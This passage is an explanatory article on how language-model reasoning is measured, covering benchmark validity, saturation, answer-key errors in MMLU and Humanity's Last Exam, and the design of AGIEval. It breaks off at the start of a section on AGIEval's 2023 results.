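# Measuring human-level reasoning in language models: the limits of standard benchmarks and of human-centric alternatives

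## What benchmarks measure and what "human-level reasoning" means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare language models. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers usually publish a new model's benchmark scores, often next to a human score on the same tasks (the human baseline). A model that matches the baseline is soon called "human-level", but whether it deserves that label depends on the tasks, the scoring rule and who the humans were. Doubts about the usual benchmarks have led some researchers to propose "human-centric" ones, a term they use in at least four senses.

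### From an ability to a score

Nobody can observe reasoning directly. Psychologists call something like this a construct, and other examples are intelligence and personality. A test designer chooses tasks that should require the construct and a rule for scoring the answers, then uses the scores to make a claim about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K as an example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems with short answers, and the scoring rule is exact match, meaning that the model's final answer must equal the stored one.

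*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, an OpenAI benchmark of about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Contractors wrote the problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the solver has to find the total. A model gets the point if its final answer is 72 (48 + 24). Other contractors solved the problems again to check them. After repairs, 1.7% of a sample still produced disagreement, so even a perfect reasoner might score slightly below 100%.

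Exact match checks only the final number, not the reasoning that led to it. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to tell good solutions from bad ones, but they had labelled solutions by the final answer alone, and some of the "correct" ones had reached it through faulty reasoning. This gap between score and claim is probably small on GSM8K, since faulty reasoning may occasionally produce a right answer but is unlikely to do so nine hundred times in a thousand. Contamination and shortcuts are more worrying. Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data. A shortcut is a way to reach the answer without using the ability being tested. The field has no agreed definition of reasoning, but Bean and colleagues mention one useful limit, that repeating a memorised answer does not count.

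### The standard suites and saturation

The best-known suites followed one another quickly: GLUE in 2018, SuperGLUE in 2019, MMLU in 2020 and GSM8K in 2021. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) averaged the results of nine tests of English, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. The average was meant to reward general knowledge of language over skill at one task, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the field came to treat it as a general marker of progress. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that by early July 2019 the top system scored 88.4 on GLUE, against an estimated 87.1 for non-expert people. It introduced eight harder tasks, on which the best system tested in the paper scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8. That gap lasted about a year. *Measuring Massive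 Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) then turned from everyday language to things people have to study. Its test, MMLU, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model tested in the paper, answered 43.9% of them correctly.

Saturation drove this succession: the leading models came to score so high that a benchmark no longer separated them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark divided by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would tend to produce. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scores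 run from 98.2% to 99.2%, R is about 0.30 and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark with n items as if it had only √n. If one counts all 500 items of MATH-500, the same five scores give an index of about 0.14, which would put it in their "low" band. In their own sensitivity check across the whole set, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changes (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band. The ranking is therefore more robust than the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

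Saturation is also different from reaching human level. Models can all score above the human baseline and still differ measurably from one another. They can also bunch together well below the ceiling, as the top five did at around 79% on LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. Saturation can be good news if the benchmark was a sound measure and the models have mastered the task, but the scores alone are not enough to establish either.

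### Kinds of validity

Construct validity would settle this. It is the extent to which a score is evidence for a claim about the construct. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of evidence for it, and GSM8K can illustrate most of them.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes content validity as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the construct or only the part that is easy to measure. GSM8K contains no proofs and nothing beyond early algebra, so its content validity is poor for claims about mathematical reasoning in general but much better for claims about arithmetic word problems. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the items, and it makes little sense to call a benchmark "valid" without specifying the claim.

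Criterion validity is how well test scores agree with a separately measured outcome. For example, an accounting firm could check whether models with higher GSM8K scores make fewer mistakes in its books. If the outcome comes later than the test, this is usually called predictive validity. Ecological validity is how closely the test situation resembles the situation the claim is about. Natalia's problem supplies exactly the numbers the solver needs, whereas someone working out whether they can afford a flat has to find the numbers and decide which ones matter. Face validity means only that a test looks right at first sight. GSM8K looks like school mathematics, but that is weak evidence of what it measures.

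External validity also matters whenever researchers use a human test on AI systems. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that a test can work well for humans but lack external validity for AI systems because it doesn't measure the same thing in them. For example, GPT-3 scored 47.4% on MMLU's college medicine questions but 29.9% on elementary mathematics, where random guessing scores 25%. An examiner could safely assume that a student with a decent medical score can do basic arithmetic, but that assumption would have been wrong for GPT-3.

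### Answer formats and prompts

The guessing rate is the score that a test-taker gets with no knowledge, and multiple choice makes it high. On MMLU, which has four options per question, it is 25%, and the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. The largest version scored 43.9%. If a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 43.9% corresponds to a k of about 25%. The largest GPT-3 therefore did about as well as someone who knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. This correction is rough, since partial knowledge lets a test-taker rule out some options. Exact match on a free numerical answer, as in GSM8K, has a guessing rate close to zero, but it gives no credit for a solution that goes wrong only in the last step.

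The wording around the question also affects the score. In zero-shot prompting the model gets only the question, while in few-shot prompting it first gets a few solved examples. Hendrycks and colleagues began each prompt with a line naming the subject, added up to five solved questions, ended with "Answer:" and took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer. The same model, the largest GPT-3, scored 43.9% with the examples and about 37.7% without them.

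Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its working before it answers. The GSM8K paper, by Cobbe and colleagues, reports an early sign of how much this can matter, though from training rather than prompting. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out the steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. A score therefore describes a model in a particular test setup, including its prompts, tools, time and software. People also do better with scrap paper and a practice exam, so a fair comparison has to state what each side had.

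### Human-level and human-like

"Human-level" means as accurate as people on a task, so its meaning depends on which people are chosen. On MMLU, workers whom Hendrycks and colleagues hired through an online marketplace got 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% by combining the 95th-percentile scores of real test-takers, where these were available, with educated guesses where they were not. GPT-3's score of 43.9% was therefore above human level by the first baseline and 46 points below it by the second.

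An average can mislead in a similar way. When the best system overtook people on GLUE's overall score, models were still far behind people on its diagnostic set, which uses sentence pairs to test things like negation and quantifiers. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80. Six language-processing researchers set the human baseline for the diagnostic set, while non-experts set the main one, but a reader who saw only the headline score would still not have known about the weakness.

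"Human-like" is a different claim from "human-level". *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "human-like" to mean similarity in the pattern of behaviour. A human-like system makes the errors people make, is uncertain where they are, and gives answers that vary as theirs do. A pocket calculator is not human-like, even though it is better than almost everyone at long division. A model that gets the same trick questions wrong as most people may be human-like with a mediocre score. The definition covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether the machine's internal processes resemble a person's.

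A language model can make individual errors that look human even when its overall pattern of errors does not. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The right answer is 46, but 23 is the number of pairs, so a student might well make the same mistake. However, GPT-3 also did better in medicine than in elementary arithmetic, which no student does.

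Which of the two properties to test depends on the purpose. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that copying human mistakes would be counterproductive when proving theorems. But judgements of humour or social appropriateness may have no correct answer apart from what people think, in which case accuracy against a single stored label measures very little.

### Four meanings of "human-centric"

One of MMLU's professional-law questions describes a man who is kept awake by a neighbour's party and calls to complain, but she hangs up on him. He fires a gun through her window, intending only to hit the ceiling, and the bullet ricochets and kills a guest. To earn the point, the model must choose the letter of the correct answer from four options: murder, two kinds of manslaughter, and unlawful discharge of a firearm.

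In a version of this case without the gun, someone tells a chatbot at midnight that the neighbours are having a party and that they have an exam in the morning, and asks what to do. Good advice depends on whether the person has already asked for quiet, whether the neighbour is friendly or frightening, and whether a friend nearby has a sofa to sleep on. Two sensible people could give different advice and both be right, and the best first reply might be a question. A model could know the law of homicide thoroughly and give useless advice here, or know little of that law and advise well, so its answer to the law item is little evidence of how it would handle this request.

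Researchers who want "human-centric" evaluation would treat this case in quite different ways. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for exams made for people, such as college entrance and lawyer qualification tests. It leaves out every subjective question, because scoring those consistently would take human experts. The shooting would fit easily in this benchmark, but the midnight question would have been removed.

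Ying and colleagues want human responses to be the standard. They asked people to rate how supportive various remarks were. One remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," was labelled "unsupportive" in the benchmark it came from, but people gave it an average of 69.4 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. In the party example, one would ask a few hundred people the same question and compare the spread of their advice with the model's. This would show whether the model advises as people do, but not whether the advice is good, since most people may handle neighbours badly.

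Another approach is to have human judges rate the model's answers. An experienced mediator could consider the whole situation and give credit to several different replies. Bean and colleagues found human ratings in only 13% of the benchmarks they reviewed, compared with 81% for exact matching. Because judges see the advice but not its results, they may favor a fluent reply that would fail in practice.

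Finally, researchers can study people using the model. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign people to receive the model's help or go without it, then compare how the two groups fare, for example whether they slept and whether they are still on speaking terms with the neighbour. This comes closest to measuring what users care about, but the outcome measure needs as much scrutiny as any benchmark item. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score but irrelevant, such as speed, and adds that higher scores with AI do not by themselves show that people have become more capable. Such scores also do not show how well the model would reason alone, because they depend on both the person and the model.

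## Measurement theory and reviews of published benchmarks

Much of the criticism of standard benchmarks comes from theory and from reviews of published benchmarks, not from new experiments on models. The theoretical work concerns what a set of questions can represent and whom a test was designed for. For the reviews, researchers read hundreds of benchmarks or rechecked answer keys.

### Can a finite set of tasks stand for general ability?

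*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues, criticizes benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability. It takes its title from a 1974 Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and when Grover opens a last door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outside.

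A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, chosen from whatever sources were available, but a claim about general ability is mostly about tasks outside the benchmark. A score supports such a claim only if there is a reason to think that the chosen tasks represent the rest, such as a theory of the ability that guided the choice. Raji and colleagues looked for such a reason in two famous benchmarks and did not find one. GLUE's designers informally asked other language researchers for ideas, got about 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. The categories in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, came from 12 branches of an existing database of English words. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about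 1% each from China and India.

GLUE also combines knowledge of how words like "not" work and knowledge of the world in one score. A fairly small test might cover how "not" works, because someone who has learned it can apply it to any topic, but no list of questions will cover everything there is to know about the world.

The argument is less convincing if it rests on finiteness alone. A poll of a thousand voters is also finite, but it can represent a country quite well because pollsters know who the voters are and can pick them at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require reasoning, so nobody can sample them at random. This is a serious problem for claims about "general reasoning" but a much smaller one for claims about tasks like transcribing telephone calls, because researchers can collect real calls. Raji and colleagues accept this. They note that shared benchmarks became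 popular in the 1980s for practical jobs like speech recognition and machine translation, and they want benchmarks to return to well-defined tasks of that kind.

Even an unsystematic collection carries some information. A model that does well in all 57 subjects of MMLU is surely more likely to do well in a 58th than a model that fails most of them, though we cannot tell from this argument how much more likely.

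### Tests calibrated on people

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues against giving human tests to language models and reading the results as human traits. It compares this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that it had died.

Their reasoning depends on how psychologists build a test. They start with a theory of some trait and write items that should reflect it. They then give the items to a sample of the people the test is for, estimate from the answers how closely each item tracks the trait, and replace the items that work badly. In the simplest model, the score on item i is

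Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the trait, αᵢ is a baseline that reflects how easy the item is, and εᵢ is noise. The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly the score rises with the trait. Psychologists estimate α and λ from human answers, and the estimates may not hold for anything other than humans. For example, a pupil who can multiply two six-digit numbers in her head probably has an excellent memory and is good at mathematics generally, so this item would have a high loading among pupils. A pocket calculator also gets the product right, but we can't conclude from this that it would be good at geometry.

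Comparing two groups on a test requires measurement invariance, which means that members of either group who have the same level of the trait being measured have the same chance of getting each score. Formally, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y), where F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the trait, y is its level, and g is the group. If this fails, a difference in scores may reflect the test rather than the trait. Researchers can't observe ξ directly, so they usually fit a factor model separately to each group's answers and check whether the loadings and intercepts agree.

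Sühr and colleagues' main example is personality. Average questionnaire scores close to people's do not show that a language model has a human-like personality, though some studies have concluded that they do. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages in one reference sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66, and many questionnaires word half of their items in reverse. On such a questionnaire, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. Its average of 3 is within the human range, even though its answers did not depend on what the items said. When researchers compared the pattern of answers across items instead of the averages, models did not show the structure that people do.

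This is good evidence about personality questionnaires, but it does not transfer directly to exams. Exam questions have right answers, so a model that always picks the same letter will fail. Exam results still show signs of the same problem. For example, GPT-3 did better in college medicine than in elementary mathematics. Researchers should therefore check for invariance before using exams to compare people and models on an underlying ability, though the argument does not establish what they would find.

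The check is also hard to do. A psychologist can sample English-speaking adults, but it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, so their scores were not independent. A plain average over questions can also distort comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a ten-point gain in law raises the average nearly six times as much as the same gain in chemistry. A company could raise its model's average by training it on law, which few people would consider an increase in general intelligence.

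François Chollet had objected to giving machines human intelligence tests for a different reason in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can study the kind of puzzle in a test, solve the general problem themselves and write the solution into a program, as happened with a program called ANALOGY in the 1960s. A good score then reflects the developers' intelligence rather than the program's. Chollet proposed keeping the methods of psychological testing but designing new tests for machines, which would measure how well they acquire new skills.

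### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that tests made for people rest on assumptions about how the test-taker works. For example, an examiner can assume that a candidate for a medical licence has not memorised much of the internet. A model, however, may succeed because of contamination, by using a shortcut, or by piecing together an answer from many similar questions.

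She models her approach to investigating this on the case of Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for tiny changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping.

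Mitchell's group did something similar with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle uses one simple concept, such as horizontal versus vertical. The researchers asked people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When people produced the right grid, they also stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some of the models' unintended rules used the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle, which someone looking at the coloured picture would not see.

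A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model found its answer, although in this study the rules nearly always matched the grids that the models produced. Scoring only the final answer can understate a model's ability to abstract as well as overstate it. When the models got the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but gave a wrong answer because they misjudged the size of the grid.

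### Prediction without a shared mechanism

The best reply to these arguments is that a test can be useful even if people and models pass it in different ways. A company that wants a model to answer customers' tax questions needs correct answers, whether or not the model thinks like an accountant. For this purpose an exam needs only criterion validity. Mitchell defines construct validity partly by whether a score predicts the broader ability, so both sides could agree to check how well scores predict it.

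Clever Hans shows why the mechanism still matters. His past results predicted his future results very well as long as someone who knew the answer stood in front of him. Anyone who understood how he did it could also have said when he would fail. Without that understanding, one can trust the prediction only in conditions similar to those already tested.

Some evidence suggests that benchmarks predict which of two models will do better. Sühr and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The models' accuracy changed on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues think this justifies using benchmarks to rank models, within limits. They cite other studies in which results on the original and new data were unrelated or inversely related, and they say that rankings are stable only among models trained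 on the same data. Different companies train their language models on different data, and people learn in an entirely different way, so beating people on one exam is weak evidence that a model will beat them on the next.

Neither side has settled how well scores predict performance in real use. Mitchell says they rarely predict it, but gives no figures. Sühr and colleagues mention three American lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented, and suggest that publicity about models passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. The worry is plausible, since a bar exam doesn't need to test whether candidates invent cases. But this is one incident, and we don't know whether exam results influenced the lawyers' trust. To measure the predictive value of scores, researchers would have to compare them with outcomes across many models and tasks, and few benchmark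 developers have attempted anything close to this.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

The evidence for that last point comes from a review by Bean and colleagues, which checked how far published work meets the standards of measurement theory. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out most of those, leaving 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

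Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Roughly 59% of the benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks.

Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that someone actually needs, while 28.5% used only tasks that researchers had made up for the benchmark. In 38.2%, at least some items came from human exams or other existing sources. Exact match was the most common scoring method, and 40.7% used no other.

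The figures on comparisons are more worrying for claims about human-level reasoning. Only 32.4% of the papers included a human baseline to compare with the model's score. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% compared results using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. If one model scores 81% and another 79% on 500 questions, a reader needs such a test or estimate to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

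The reliability of these percentages is decent but not high. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their mean agreement was .524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, .524 would mean that the reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. A count of papers with a human baseline is probably more trustworthy than a count of "contested" definitions, which depends more on the reviewer's opinion.

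The review's selection of papers also has limits. It missed benchmarks in specialist journals and the important ones that companies often publish without going through a conference. Because the search looked for words like "language model" in titles and abstracts, it found only 14 papers from 2018 and 2019. Machine screening removed 1,667 papers. In a trial on 50 papers, its F1 score, which combines wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions, was 84%, so it probably removed some relevant papers. This would distort the percentages only if those papers differed from the ones that remained. The review also counts an obscure benchmark as much as one that every AI company uses, so it describes what researchers publish better than it describes the scores that people read about.

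### The eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Benchmark designers should define the ability they want to measure and keep other demands, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score. They should choose items that represent the whole task, disclose the weaknesses of any older dataset they reuse, and prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions secret. They should also report the statistical uncertainty, study the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark supports their claims.

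The advice about choosing items is especially relevant to exams written for people. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Success on it would be poor evidence that a model can handle large or awkward numbers. Human exams also hardly ever ask one question in five different wordings, because that would be pointless for people, but small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

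GSM8K passes some parts of the checklist and fails others when Bean and colleagues apply it. The benchmark uses newly written problems, and the GSM8K paper describes the skills involved and reports results over several runs. However, no questions were kept secret, and the paper does not analyse the errors. Arithmetic slips could also lower a model's score even if its reasoning was sound. The model in the GSM8K paper had a calculator for this reason, but other researchers who use the benchmark may not provide one. Bean and colleagues would address this in the scoring by accepting an unevaluated expression as an answer. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support.

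### Errors in MMLU's answer key

A benchmark could satisfy most of this checklist and still contain wrong answers. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 5,700 questions, 100 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Fourteen experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. They consulted the original source where they could.

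More than 9% of the sampled questions had some error. Since the sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, Gema and colleagues adjusted for subject size and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Error rates vary widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about 30 of them had the wrong answer in the key. Some chemistry questions had been garbled in copying, so that part of the question appeared as option A and the last option was missing. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is not included. In one logic question, the formula (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C is marked correct, but the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C is marked wrong.

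Some faults on the list are less serious than others. Many law questions don't say which country's law applies, and the experts counted this as a fault, but a model that assumes American law will often choose the intended answer. In professional law and formal logic, models scored at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues see as possible evidence that the models had memorised the answer key. That may be right for logic, but in law the models could also have scored well by assuming American law.

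Gema and colleagues also report that correcting the errors changes the ranking of models. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th to first. However, only 43 error-free questions remained, and the scores of 0.93 for first place and 0.91 for fifth differ by a single question. Some of the rise also comes from the smaller field, since the original ranks go down to 56th and the new ones cover only ten models. The study's evidence for the number of errors is therefore much more convincing than its evidence for their effect on rankings.

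### How wrong keys cap a score

Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and that about 65 are faulty, the same proportion as in MMLU. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the key gives a wrong answer to all 65. A test-taker who knows everything scores only 93.5%, because the correct answers to those 65 questions are marked wrong. A model that scores 96% must have given the same wrong answer as the key at least 25 times. It may have been lucky, made the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key, or memorised the key. In each case, the increase from 93.5% to 96% is no sign of better knowledge.

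The real cap on MMLU scores is less sharp because some faulty questions are only ambiguous. If a perfect test-taker matched the answer key on a quarter of the 65 faulty questions, the score would be about 95%. Models had passed 90% by 2024, so they were already close to the range where scores mean little.

Wrong keys also blur the scores below the cap. Let e be the share of faulty questions, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and m how often its answer agrees with the key on the faulty ones. The reported score is then

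S = (1 − e)a + em

With e = 6.5% and a reported score of 90%, a could be as high as 96.3% if the model never agrees with a faulty key, or as low as 89.3% if it always does. So to tell how far a particular score is off, one has to know how the model answered the faulty questions, even if the exact error rate is known.

### Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached the top score on MMLU, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI put together a much harder test called Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes it. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed to its 2,500 questions, attracted partly by prizes worth $500,000. About 41% of the questions are mathematics. Others ask the model to translate an inscription on a Roman tombstone, or to say how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.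 Every question has a short answer that a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and its later GPT-5 scored 25.3%.

The organisers say a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

The method used to make the exam hard also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it generally went forward only if the models failed. But a model that answers correctly is also marked wrong if the contributor's own answer is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submissions had wrong keys and the models could solve 80% of the sound ones, the filter would remove 760 of the 950 sound questions and hardly any of the 50 faulty ones, raising the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but any filter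 of this kind will tend to raise that share. Human reviewers then assessed the remaining questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

Several groups have since checked the answers. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The most thorough check is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from the Chinese company Alibaba went through the whole exam and repaired what it could.

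| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | a sample of 200 questions | experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | a biology, chemistry and health subset | about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough |
| FutureHouse, as told by The Decoder | chemistry and biology | about 29% wrong or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | all 2,500 questions | 668 accepted unchanged, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |

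These results conflict less than they seem to. With 200 questions, chance could move the 15.4% by about five points either way. The figures for biology and chemistry depend on how much disagreement is needed to reject a question. The organisers argue for using several reviewers and letting the question's author reply, because a single reviewer may not know of evidence such as an old paper that confirms the answer. That seems reasonable, although they are defending their own exam.

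The 73% of the exam in the last row includes questions that are not known to be wrong. Zhai and colleagues marked a question "uncertain" when they lacked the expertise or evidence to decide, which was common in engineering and the humanities. Many of their revisions change only the written explanation, which does not affect the score.

They then tested models on the text-only questions in the old and new versions. Scores rose by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro going from 40.4% to 48.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%. On questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2 went from 14.4% to 52.5%. Comparing the gains on these questions with the gains on the full exam suggests that the changed questions make up about a quarter of the exam. Although the corrections raised scores substantially, none of the seven models with published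 results overtook another.

The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised questions. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that the original answer key had marked wrong.

The new key is also open to question. Zhai and colleagues used leading models' answers to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which could bias the key towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. One of the corrections is debatable. The question describes a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word, and asks how often the second accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips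 round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is exactly always, which is right in theory but ignores the rounding on real machines. The organisers have announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

Zhai and colleagues measured how much the errors mattered by rerunning the models. A critique of a benchmark's design doesn't provide such a figure. For example, GSM8K has been public for years and has no secret questions, so there is good reason to suspect that some models have seen the answers, but this could have raised a given model's score by one point or by thirty. To find out, researchers can write new problems of the same kind and measure how far the score falls.

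## AGIEval: testing models on exams written for people

Benchmark designers can reuse the many questions already written for human exams instead of writing new ones. Zhong and colleagues at Microsoft did this with AGIEval, which they released in 2023 and published in June 2024 at NAACL, a conference on language processing. The name refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the range of abilities that a person has.

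### The case for real exams

Zhong and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, consist mostly of artificial datasets designed to test particular machine skills. In GLUE, for example, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task few people do in their work. In their view, such tasks mainly test simple text understanding and misrepresent how well a model would handle complex real-world problems.

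AGIEval's tasks were meant to require the kind of thinking that people use to solve problems, and to matter in real life. The team chose official admission and qualification exams to meet both aims, and its main evidence is how many people take them: about 12 million a year for the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and 1.7 million for the SAT, an American one. These numbers show that the exams matter to people, but an exam can matter a great deal to the people who take it and still look nothing like what they do afterwards. A driving theory test, for example, has people answer multiple-choice questions rather than drive.

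MMLU had already moved towards subjects that people study, but Zhong and colleagues say AGIEval differs from it in two ways. AGIEval has questions in Chinese as well as English, and it uses official exams, whereas they found the source of MMLU's questions unclear. The difference in sources is probably smaller than it sounds, because MMLU's expert baseline used real test-takers' scores for some subjects, which suggests that some of its questions also come from real exams.

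### Where the 8,062 questions came from

AGIEval has 8,062 questions in 20 tasks. The team collected the Gaokao and SAT questions from public websites and took the rest from previously published datasets.

| Exam | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gaokao (eight subjects, nine tasks) | 2,080 | newly collected |
| SAT (English and maths) | 426 | newly collected |
| Chinese lawyer qualification exam | 2,000 | JEC-QA |
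| Chinese civil service exam | 1,302 | LogiQA |
| LSAT, for American law schools | 1,000 | earlier LSAT datasets |
| American school maths contests (AMC and AIME) | 1,000 | MATH |
| GRE and GMAT, for graduate and business schools | 254 | AQuA-RAT |

The new material therefore makes up 2,506 questions, or 31% of the benchmark. The civil service set consists of 651 questions that each appear twice, in the original Chinese and in English translation, so the benchmark has at most 7,411 different questions.

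Exam questions taken from an existing dataset are still real exam questions, but a model may already have been trained on them. JEC-QA's creators kept its test questions private, so Zhong and colleagues took AGIEval's lawyer-exam questions from the training set. A developer who had used JEC-QA in the ordinary way, training a model on that set before testing it on the private questions, would have trained it on questions that are now in AGIEval.

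### One question and its score

One of the SAT maths questions gives two equations,

3x + 4y = −23
2y − x = −19

and asks for the solution (x, y). The options are (A) (−5, −2), (B) (3, −8), (C) (4, −6) and (D) (9, −6). When the team asked GPT-4 to show its working, it rewrote the second equation as x = 2y + 19, substituted this into the first to get 10y + 57 = −23, and found that y = −8 and x = 3. It chose B, which is correct.

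The model gets one point for B and nothing for any other letter, whatever its working, and the score for a task is the percentage of questions it gets right. A student who had forgotten how to solve simultaneous equations could get the same point by trying each pair of numbers until one fitted both equations, so even a sensible exam question may not measure the skill it appears to.

Two of the tasks are not multiple choice: the contest maths and a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank Gaokao maths questions, where the answer has to match the stored one. GPT-4 got 15.3% of the fill-in questions right, compared with 50.7% of the multiple-choice questions from the same exam. Guessing explains only part of this gap. With four options, someone who knew 34% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 50.7%, and 34% is still more than twice 15.3%. The fill-in questions may be harder, or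 the scoring may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form.

### The results in 2023

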